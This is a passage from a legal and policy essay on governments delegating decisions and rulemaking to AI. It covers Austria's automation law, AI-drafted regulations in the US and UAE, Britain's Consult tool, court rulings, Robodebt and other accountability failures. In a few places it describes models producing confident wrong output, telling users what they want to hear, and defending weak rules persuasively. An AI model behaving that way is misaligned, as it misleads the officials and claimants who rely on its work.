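Supporters described the Austrian law as narrower than its text. In the September debate, the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, and the government member Wolfgang Gerstl said that no decision would simply be left to an AI. APA-OTS's *WKÖ-Danninger* (2026) reports that the Economic Chamber, which represents businesses, also expected the law to serve mainly simple, standardised mass procedures. Section 18a does not limit the law to such uses. The drafters wrote that discretion and vague terms do not by themselves rule out full automation, particularly where an authority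 can decide in advance how it will use its discretion.

A ministry could therefore add hardship waivers to its list without a vote in parliament if it concluded that the state of technology made them suitable. As models improve, more types of case become suitable, so the permission expands without any amendment. The Green member Süleyman Zorba complained that authorities would choose where to use automation, and Markus Tschank of the Freedom Party called the law an authorisation stockpiled for later use. Governments often fill in the details of a statute by regulation, and a published regulation at least shows who made the choice. But members who voted for automated fee notices also authorised whatever automation a minister later considers technically feasible.

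Constitutional law sets some limits on such breadth. Article 18 of the Austrian constitution requires statutes to determine administrative action in sufficient detail, and epicenter.works argues that section 18a does not. The German Federal Constitutional Court similarly requires parliament to decide essential matters itself, especially those affecting fundamental rights. Judges developed both rules mainly to stop parliaments from leaving too much to ministers and officials. AI agents add to this problem because the same open wording can delegate more to a model than to an official.

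When parliament allows waivers for "undue hardship" and officials decide the cases, people in the department work out what the phrase means. They discuss difficult cases, the minister issues guidance, and members of parliament can ask why carers keep being refused. If a model decides instead, its training settles much of the meaning, and the supplier's engineers probably never had the waiver statute in mind. A law authorising the model makes its decisions legal, but it doesn't return the choices about meaning to people whom voters can hold to account.

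Legislators could narrow the gap by authorising the agent for one benefit at a time. They could let it grant waivers but not refuse them, set the standard it must meet in testing, and require the department to approve it again whenever the supplier changes the model. Each condition reduces the savings that made automation attractive. If the agent can only grant waivers, an official must still decide every doubtful case, and a lenient agent could give away public money without any claimant having reason to complain.

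### Whether capable models make the old line obsolete

Legislators have had two reasons for separating fixed rules from discretion. The first is that machines could not weigh unusual circumstances, so a program would have decided hardship cases badly. The second is that when a statute leaves a choice open, someone with authority has to make that choice and answer for it.

Language models have greatly weakened the first reason. An agent can read a letter about a carer's room, connect it to the rent and explain why the household has less to spare than one would expect from its income. If section 35a rests only on the belief that machines cannot consider an individual case, parliament should reconsider it. Keeping officials in charge also makes claimants wait longer, and the outcome may depend on which official handles the case.

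The second reason applies however well the machine performs. A program that waives debts for people below a set income is crude, but an official chose the threshold and can defend or change it. A capable agent makes better distinctions, but officials haven't chosen most of them in advance. Greater ability can make this problem harder to see, because officials have less reason to check decisions that are nearly always sensible.

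Section 35a also draws its line in an awkward place. It forbids a department from automating a simple formula if the statute contains the word "may", but it could allow a learned model to resolve a difficult dispute about how many hours someone worked if the law attached a fixed consequence to the answer. Programmers interpret the law even when they write fixed rules, as Galetta and Hofmann's criticism of the section suggests.

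A better test would be how far officials had settled the outcome before the machine received the case. German law already allows guidelines for typical cases, and these would meet the test for the files they plainly cover, even where the statute uses the word "may". But if the agent also sorts the typical files from the unusual ones, it again decides which claimants reach a person.

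## Rules and policies drafted by AI

The argument for letting a program apply guidelines to typical cases assumes that officials wrote the guidelines. Governments have also begun to use AI to draft guidelines, regulations and statutes, so a model that decides no cases may still shape the rules for every claimant.

### The argument from enactment

A draft has no legal force until parliament passes it, or a minister or agency with the power to make regulations adopts it. Whoever drafts the text has no share in that power, so on this argument a government gives none away by having an AI draft it. British courts take a similar view of statutes. In *Pickin* (1974), a landowner claimed that the railways board had misled parliament into passing an act that deprived him of a strip of land. The House of Lords refused to investigate, because courts must apply an act that parliament has passed, however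 it came about. American nondelegation tests would not prevent AI drafting either, since Congress keeps all its power when it votes on a text it did not write.

Legislators have long voted on text that other people wrote. In Britain, specialist government lawyers called parliamentary counsel write most government bills from instructions that civil servants prepare, and lobbyists offer legislators finished clauses. Parliamentary counsel come closest to the role that governments have in mind for AI, because they are supposed to have no policy of their own. But they also question their instructions. If a department asks for a rule about "reasonable rent", counsel will ask what size of household it has in mind, and somebody in the department then has to decide.

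Officials can prompt a model to generate such questions, but it can also supply a plausible answer instead. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) compares language models to law clerks and junior attorneys, who are diligent and well informed but need close review. Unlike a good junior attorney's work, a model's output may sound just as confident when it is wrong, and it tends to match what users want to hear. If asked to defend a weak position, a model will probably produce a respectable argument.

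Bias in a model's draft is harder to spot than bias in a lobbyist's, because knowing that a model wrote it doesn't tell readers which way it leans. Readers of a lobbyist's draft know whose interests it serves and can look for the clause that serves them. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may affect what a model writes about it. If most of that writing treats overpaid benefits as a problem of fraud, a draft on hardship waivers may be full of safeguards against dishonest claimants, even though no minister requested them.

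### What a draft settles before the vote

Suppose the department asks a model to draft a regulation on undue hardship. The draft treats rent as unavoidable up to the average for the household's size. The rule is clear, the explanation reads well and the minister signs it, but nobody has considered whether a room for a disabled child's carer should count. An official writing the rule might also have overlooked carers, but would have had to choose a measure of rent and might have wondered whom it would hurt. Someone who only reads the finished draft has to notice the omission without having worked through that choice.

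The draft is also the default, so anyone who wants a different rule must find the time and the arguments to change it. The UK Parliament can amend a bill clause by clause, but it can normally only approve or reject a minister's regulations. That power resembles the right of refusal that was not enough to make the High Authority's delegation lawful in *Meroni*.

Faster drafting makes both problems worse. Ascher argues that officials should generate no more text than they can review, and should not use a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's conclusion that the rule fits all relevant precedent. Parliament's capacity for review is harder to expand than a department's, because faster drafting does not add sitting days.

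Defenders of AI drafting can fairly reply that few legislators read long bills now, and Ascher accepts that senior officials have always depended on fallible subordinates. But when people write the draft, someone in the department has thought about each clause and can explain it to a committee. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, warns that people who skip the writing find it "easy to skip the thinking". The argument from enactment is right about who makes the law, but it is a weaker guide to legitimacy if the people who enact a rule don't know which choices it contains.

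### Gemini and the deregulation tool

In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported on the plan the following month, using department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Given a topic from the audience, it produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

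The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. According to notes of a January 2026 meeting, he said the department didn't need a very good rule: "We want good enough." Since President Trump's return to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes in rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains.

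ProPublica found that the department had already used AI to draft one rule, a then unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing". By August 2026 the department was also using agentic AI to categorise public comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

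In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained slides describing an earlier, more ambitious plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump had set up that January. As quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the Post reported that an AI tool was to analyse about 200,000 federal rules and mark roughly half for elimination by January 2026. According to the slides, the tool would draft all the submission documents for attorneys to edit. Geek News Central's *DOGE Has Built an AI Tool* (2025) reports that the slides also credited the tool with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department and with writing all of the consumer finance bureau's deregulations.

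The word "decisions" conflicts with the argument from enactment, under which the tool only made suggestions. The target date passed without a repeal on that scale, but the idea has survived inside agencies. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents.

### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates has gone further by planning to build AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would monitor the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* gives a target of making legislation up to 70% faster by using AI in research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, but gives no target for accuracy.

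A white paper that the UAE government (2026) produced with the technology company Presight and the consultants PwC describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with people remaining the decision-makers at every critical point. The government's AI system was still in development in November 2026, when Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Al Bayan reported that the system would find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. A new federal decree-law bars AI systems from taking over government authorities' decision-making powers and requires human review of their output, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

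The UAE is a federation of monarchies with a mainly advisory national council, so enacting a law there does not connect it to voters as it would in a parliamentary democracy. The plan would still raise a question of legitimacy in a democracy, because the AI system would propose which laws to change as well as how to word them. Parties in a parliamentary system compete at elections over which laws to change. A minister who steadily receives well-argued amendments can reject any of them and still spend the year considering changes the system proposed. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects the plan to make business rules change more often, which would also leave less time to debate each change.

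### Sorting consultation responses in Britain

British officials use AI at an earlier stage, to analyse responses to public consultations on proposals. The Incubator for AI, a government unit, developed a tool for this called Consult. Consult derives a list of themes from all the answers to a question, and officials revise the list. A language model then assigns themes to each answer.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections, which drew about 2,200 responses. Six expert reviewers divided the answers among themselves, checked the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them where necessary. They changed nothing in 60% of cases. The researchers also calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned themes. For example, if Consult assigns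 only theme A where the reviewer finds A and C, its one theme is correct but it has missed the other, so it scores 0.67.

A later test used more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The figures come from Makinson and colleagues and from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
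|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82, against two groups | 0.74 |

These results are good, and newer models would probably do better. But the Scottish reviewers started from Consult's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. The government also reported that Consult's answers matched those of at least one group of water reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because when the groups disagreed it could match either one, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison.

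In the Scottish test, Consult was weak at noticing points outside its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, and reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed a label saying that the respondent had given no reason. Some of these changes were the reviewers' own mistakes, and reviewers later thought that an earlier, longer list of themes had covered most of the missing points. Makinson and colleagues considered the errors minor because they hardly affected the ranking of themes, although the two most common themes swapped places in one question.

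Ranking matters more if a consultation is a kind of opinion poll than if its purpose is to discover what the department has overlooked. In the second case, a single letter about carers' rooms may be worth more than 300 saying that the rent limit is too low. English law requires a public body to take responses conscientiously into account, and a ranked list alone would hardly show that it had. In the water review, staff partly dealt with this by reading stakeholders' responses in detail, but noticing an unusual point from an ordinary member of the public still depended mainly on the tool. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which would be less than two seconds per response if they had looked at them all.

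In May 2025 the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and the sorting. The rollout has been slower than the announcement suggested. As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described tests on a small number of live consultations, no capacity to take on new ones, and plans for wider use in 2027.

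### The American duty to consider comments

American agencies have a stricter duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make or repeal most binding rules must publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final rule. Courts require the agency to answer significant comments, broadly those that, if correct, would give it reason to change the rule. A court can set aside a rule if the agency does not explain how the evidence supports its choice.

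In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a Department of Transportation agency's repeal of a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had doubts about the belts but had not considered requiring airbags alone. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. An option missing from a draft can therefore lead a court to block the rule. Agencies explain their choices in the preamble, which the presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly dismissed as mostly "word salad".

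An agency doesn't break the law merely by having AI read public comments. Agency heads rarely read them personally, and staff are allowed to sift evidence for a decision-maker. AI might even serve commenters better than overworked staff do, because it can read all of a very large file. But it is difficult to show that the AI found every point that mattered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether commenters support, oppose or take no position on a proposal. Those labels don't show whether an objection is new or correct.

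Ascher doubts that an agency can verify an AI tool's summary of thousands of comments without repeating the work. The agency could test the tool on past rulemakings, or check whether the summary includes comments that staff have independently identified as significant. Both tests measure general reliability, but a court may strike down a rule because the agency neglected one comment. Where verification is impractical, Ascher thinks agencies may have to do without the tool.

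AI-written replies to objections raise a different problem. Suppose a carers' organisation objects that the hardship regulation ignores carers' rooms. The tool files this under "rent limit too low", and the published reply explains why the limit is generally reasonable. The reply is fluent but misses the point, so a court could reject it. A better model might take seconds to write a persuasive defence of the rule that addresses the objection. Judges mostly examine the agency's stated reasons, so they might accept this reply even if no official had considered changing the rule.

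That would formally satisfy the duty but defeat its purpose, which is to let comments change an official's mind. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. If prompts showed that officials had asked a model to defend a rule before anyone read the objections, a challenger could make a similar argument. Ascher recommends that officials reviewing a draft see the prompts behind it, partly so they can tell whether the prompts steered the model towards a conclusion.

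A post on the Yale blog Notice & Comment argues that agencies generally cannot comply with the Administrative Procedure Act if they buy models under standard commercial terms, because those terms don't entitle them to enough information about how the models were trained. That claim is too broad if officials use a model only for drafting and can justify the rule from evidence they have checked. It is more convincing where the model supplies the evidence, for example by estimating how many households a rule would harm.

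### Court rulings of 2026

Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on whether an agency meets its duty when AI reads comments or writes the replies. The closest ruling of 2026 concerned grants. Two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Bloomberg (2026), the employee who entered the prompts did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

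On 7 May, the federal judge Colleen McMahon held the cancellations unconstitutional. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that they violated freedom of speech by targeting disfavoured ideas, and equal protection by targeting grants that mentioned a particular race or sex. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The judge replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own. She also found that DOGE had no authority to direct the cancellations, according to *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

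Another court told the federal health department to stop using AI to cite fake studies in its invitations to apply for grants, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

The humanities ruling partly supports the argument from enactment, because it treats AI output the government adopts as the government's own. But the judge attributed the output to the government to hold it responsible, which is different from finding that officials had thought about each grant. An agency that publishes an AI-written reply to the carers' organisation could not disown the reply by blaming the model, but it would still have to satisfy a court that it had considered the organisation's objection.

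## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

The judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own. Under that ruling, people know whom to sue, but not who can explain a mistake or what will happen to those at fault. Suppose that for a year the agent in the hardship case undervalues the cost of caring for a disabled child, and the department refuses 3,000 waivers that experienced officials would have granted. The department is legally responsible for the refusals, but somebody still has to find the error, admit it and correct it.

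### The parts of accountability

The usual parts of accountability, as in the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of 2007, are a duty to explain, a body that judges and possible consequences. An honest official who wants to explain the 3,000 refusals may be unable to, so with automated decisions it makes sense to treat knowledge as a separate part:

- Someone owes the account, such as the minister or the official in charge of the agent.
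- A body can demand it, such as a parliamentary committee, a court or an ombudsman.
- Someone knows, or can find out, that the agent undervalued care, when that began and why.
- Consequences follow, for the claimants who need their money back and for anyone at fault.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. A minister can apologise to a committee without knowing what went wrong. A department can repay every claimant while the people who ignored the complaints keep their jobs.

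### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We hold people responsible for what a machine does because they control it, and control requires knowing roughly how the machine will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. A learning machine acts on rules that nobody wrote and may change them after it leaves the factory. Matthias reasoned that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, blaming either is unfair. Society must then give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

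Critics reply that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. An employer who sends out an untrained driver doesn't know which car the driver will hit. Likewise, a department that has tested its agent knows that some claimants will wrongly lose, even if it can't say which. People chose the agent, wrote its instructions, gave it access to the payment system and, most importantly, keep it running. The department may have had no reason to suspect a problem with carers in January, but by June, after fifty similar complaints, it can hardly say it didn't know.

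Matthias's argument is also about blame, but much public accountability doesn't depend on blame. A minister must explain and correct officials' mistakes even if the minister knew nothing about them, and a state can owe repayment even if everyone acted carefully. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability.

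The reply leaves two difficulties. First, the supplier, the purchasing team and the supervising official may each have acted reasonably, so nobody deserves much blame for a serious harm. This is tolerable if claimants get their money back. Second, a minister who accepts responsibility for the refusals may still be unable to say why the agent made them. This is more serious, because a department that can't explain an error can't be confident it has corrected it.

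### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed for other reasons. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared recipients' reported earnings with annual incomes in tax office records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from an annual figure. If recipients did not supply their fortnightly earnings, the department spread the annual income evenly across fortnights and treated the average as what they had earned in each one.

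Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, A$19,500 in all, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no earnings. The department averages her income over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden earnings of A$750 in every fortnight on benefits. It then bills her for the supposed overpayment.

Averaging can work for someone with a steady wage. Officials had rarely used it before Robodebt, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. Robodebt made it routine and left recipients to disprove the debt. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed.

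The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion but, according to the commission, saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million.

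### Warnings and what became of them

The commission's report of July 2023 shows that people inside and outside government identified the flaw repeatedly. These warnings come from the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report*:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not comply with it | Human Services removed references to averaging from its proposal |
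| 2014 | In an internal analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount | Work on the scheme sped up |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and kept averaging |
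| 2017 | The consultants PwC prepared a critical report | The department never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice in draft |

Some bodies had the power to demand an account, but the departments kept information from them. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then sent it with a false assurance that Human Services had dealt with the problem. The ombudsman relied on the department's word that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited his report in their defence. In 2019 he removed a section on legality from another report after the new head of Human Services pressed him to.

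The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not use Carney's ruling. The department could lose individual cases and continue with everyone else. The commission concluded that individual rights of review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. This is a problem for any defence of variant C that relies on appeals, because an appeal corrects one refusal and somebody has to connect it to the other 2,999.

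The scheme began to collapse when Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General advised against averaging in September 2019. The minister learned of the advice five weeks later, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November.

### Ministers, officials and the consequences

In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a brief containing advice that the proposal needed new legislation. The paper that went to Cabinet the next month said that the department would not change how it assessed income. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It also found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had known the paper was misleading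 and kept quiet.

The commission also criticised later ministers. It found that Alan Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and that Stuart Robert had defended the accuracy of the debts with figures he knew could not be right. It found that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, had been entitled to trust her officials' assurance, and it left her wider responsibility for the department to "Parliament and the electorate".

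The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector found that decision flawed because its head had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

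It referred nobody for prosecution. The admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal trial, partly because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions from the investigation. An inquiry can therefore obtain an explanation that a criminal court can't use. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the attorney-general told parliament that every investigation arising from the royal commission had finished. The scheme had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

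The two commissions also disagreed about how far a minister may rely on officials. The anti-corruption commission reasoned that ministers lack the time, and usually the ability, to re-examine what their departments have certified. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of key findings against him. Michael Keating, a former head of the prime minister's department, replies in Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* that a minister must probe such advice and check that the policy makes sense. He argues that anyone could see that averaging misstates irregular earnings, and that Morrison therefore remains responsible even though he was not corrupt.

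Keating has the better argument about political responsibility, which has never depended on a minister being dishonest. The dispute matters for AI agents because their faults are rarely so obvious. If a minister may rely on a department's assurance that an agent works, and the department relies on the supplier's, each can truthfully say that someone else vouched for it.

Voters had little chance to judge the scheme while it ran. Morrison, by then prime minister, won the election of May 2019, six months before averaging stopped. His government lost in 2022 to a party that had promised the royal commission, but voters had many other reasons for their votes. Some officials had left by the time the facts came out, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could face disciplinary findings.

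Robodebt's victims did better in court. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). After the royal commission published what officials had known, the claimants reopened the case. Those disclosures helped them win another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

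### What simple automation shows about AI agents

Robodebt did not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, because it used division and its designers could predict what averaging would do. The 2014 analysis had shown them the result. Bill Browne argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw. A current agent might have asked the woman in the example for her payslips and found no debt. The scheme is therefore poor evidence that agents would make the same mistake.

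The case is better evidence about institutions. Accountability failed for four years even though the rule could be stated in one sentence and lawyers had explained in writing what was wrong with it. A more explainable AI agent would not have helped, because officials hid the explanation. In 2017 the department added a manual step before it used averaging, but the debts remained unlawful, so full automation was not the only problem.

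An agent could also make such warnings harder to give. Carney could condemn averaging after seeing one case, because the same formula produced every debt. But a tribunal that overturns an agent's decision to refuse a carer sees only one questionable judgement about one household, and would need many files to find a pattern. The royal commission warned that with more complex AI, failures could spread faster and be harder to trace. However, a department can choose to run thousands of old files through an agent to look for a pattern.

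### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits. Its software was closer to an AI agent than Robodebt's. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a self-learning model scored applications for risk, using Dutch citizenship as one factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but did not know why the model had picked them, so they could not have explained the selection to a parent who asked.

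People were responsible for the harshest part. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. In 2017, an in-house lawyer advised that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her memo did not reach parliament until 2020.

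In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month. This political consequence was heavier than any in Australia, but it was brief. An election was due in March, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he led the next government. A collective resignation shows that a government accepts responsibility, but it also lets everyone avoid deciding who did what.

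### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. If Diella were really a minister, no person would be in charge of government contracts, so there would be nobody to question or dismiss.

The presidential decree was more cautious. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual AI minister, so the duty to answer stayed with someone parliament can remove. The opposition Democratic Party called the arrangement unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, which excludes software. The government's best answer is that the decree appointed nobody new and only added a project to Rama's duties. That answer is legally convincing,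 but it implies that the AI's ministerial title was for show.

Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's online services portal and, according to the government, had helped issue about 36,600 documents by the time of the announcement. That work is useful and involves little judgement. In its first months with the new title, Diella delivered a recorded speech to parliament, but the government did not publicly identify any contract it had awarded. In December 2025 anti-corruption investigators had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest over alleged tender-rigging. The allegations did not concern Diella's output, but they illustrate that the people who control an incorruptible system can still be open to corruption.

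Under the decree, Diella is a government project with a minister's title. The danger is that Rama could blame Diella when a tender goes wrong. The decree gives parliament a good reply, provided someone in his office can explain what the system did.

### The supplier

Giving that explanation may require a company's help. Diella's developers built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. In the hardship case, the department has the claimants' files and its instructions to the agent, but the supplier knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the last update. If refusals to carers doubled in March, the department may need the supplier to find out why, and the supplier may be able to establish only that a new version behaves differently.

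The supplier of an automated system answers to the department under a contract, and its executives answer to shareholders. A parliamentary committee can call the executives as witnesses but can't dismiss them, and they may treat the details of the system as trade secrets. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, with warnings about its limits, even though the company would not reveal how it weighted the factors.

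Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a supplier holds the knowledge about a system. The state-owned Post Office relied on Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, to accuse its branch managers of theft. Courts convicted more than 900 of them on Horizon evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and when branch managers sued, the Post Office resisted disclosing it, arguing among other things that it did not control the log. In 2024 the head of Fujitsu's European business told members of parliament that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, but the hearing could not make Fujitsu pay.

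A department can also refuse information that its contractors have. The royal commission found that when PwC had almost finished its critical report on Robodebt, Campbell decided that Human Services should not receive it. Requiring suppliers to disclose more would not have prevented this, because the department did not want the report.

The law on liability for AI agents also has gaps, especially for the companies that develop the models, according to Rossini (2026) in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies should enforce accountability for both their own and their vendors' use of AI. Making suppliers liable would help pay for mistakes and might lead them to test more carefully. But damages go to whoever can prove a loss, and a company can pay them without explaining anything to parliament.

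The minister's strongest sanction against the supplier is to cancel the contract, but this threat weakens as the agent takes over more of the work. If the department has dismissed its hardship officials, switching the agent off would leave thousands of claimants without a decision. The supplier knows this, so it has less reason to explain itself to the minister.

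## Whether an official's approval makes the decision human

A department that cannot fully explain its agent and depends on a supplier to run it can still have an official approve every letter. Defenders of this practice usually argue that the agent only recommends, and that the official keeps the power to decide because he or she may refuse any draft. Variant A of the hardship case supports this argument, since the official studies the file for half an hour. In variant B the official spends 18 seconds on each draft, though the signature has the same formal effect.

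### What an official needs in order to decide

An approval is the official's own decision only if the official could realistically have decided otherwise. A "reject" button alone is not enough. The official needs the power to change the outcome, and enough knowledge of the law and of the agent's typical faults to see when a change is needed. The official also needs the agent's summary, the evidence behind it, time to read that evidence, and freedom to disagree without penalty.

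Without meaning to, a department can easily take away an official's time and freedom to disagree. Suppose it expects 200 approvals an hour, and rejecting a draft means deciding the case from scratch, which takes half an hour. Each rejection then takes as long as 100 approvals, so the target discourages disagreement even if no manager mentions it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), saw this risk early. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted reviewers to have authority to override a system and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for using it.

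The official also needs information about the system. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, derives this from the 1976 case *Tameside*, which established that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In that case, the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them.

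Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to inform itself includes finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. Courts apply this duty leniently and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that the existing test can become more demanding without being changed, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more it needs to know about it.

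In variant B, the department could meet much of this duty by testing the agent thoroughly and giving officials the results. But good test results, like a good audit, would not show whether the agent's draft in the claimant's case was right.

### When a recommendation is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has looked beyond who formally makes a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method to her but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

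Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the court had to determine whether SCHUFA had made one. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also affected people significantly, because banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

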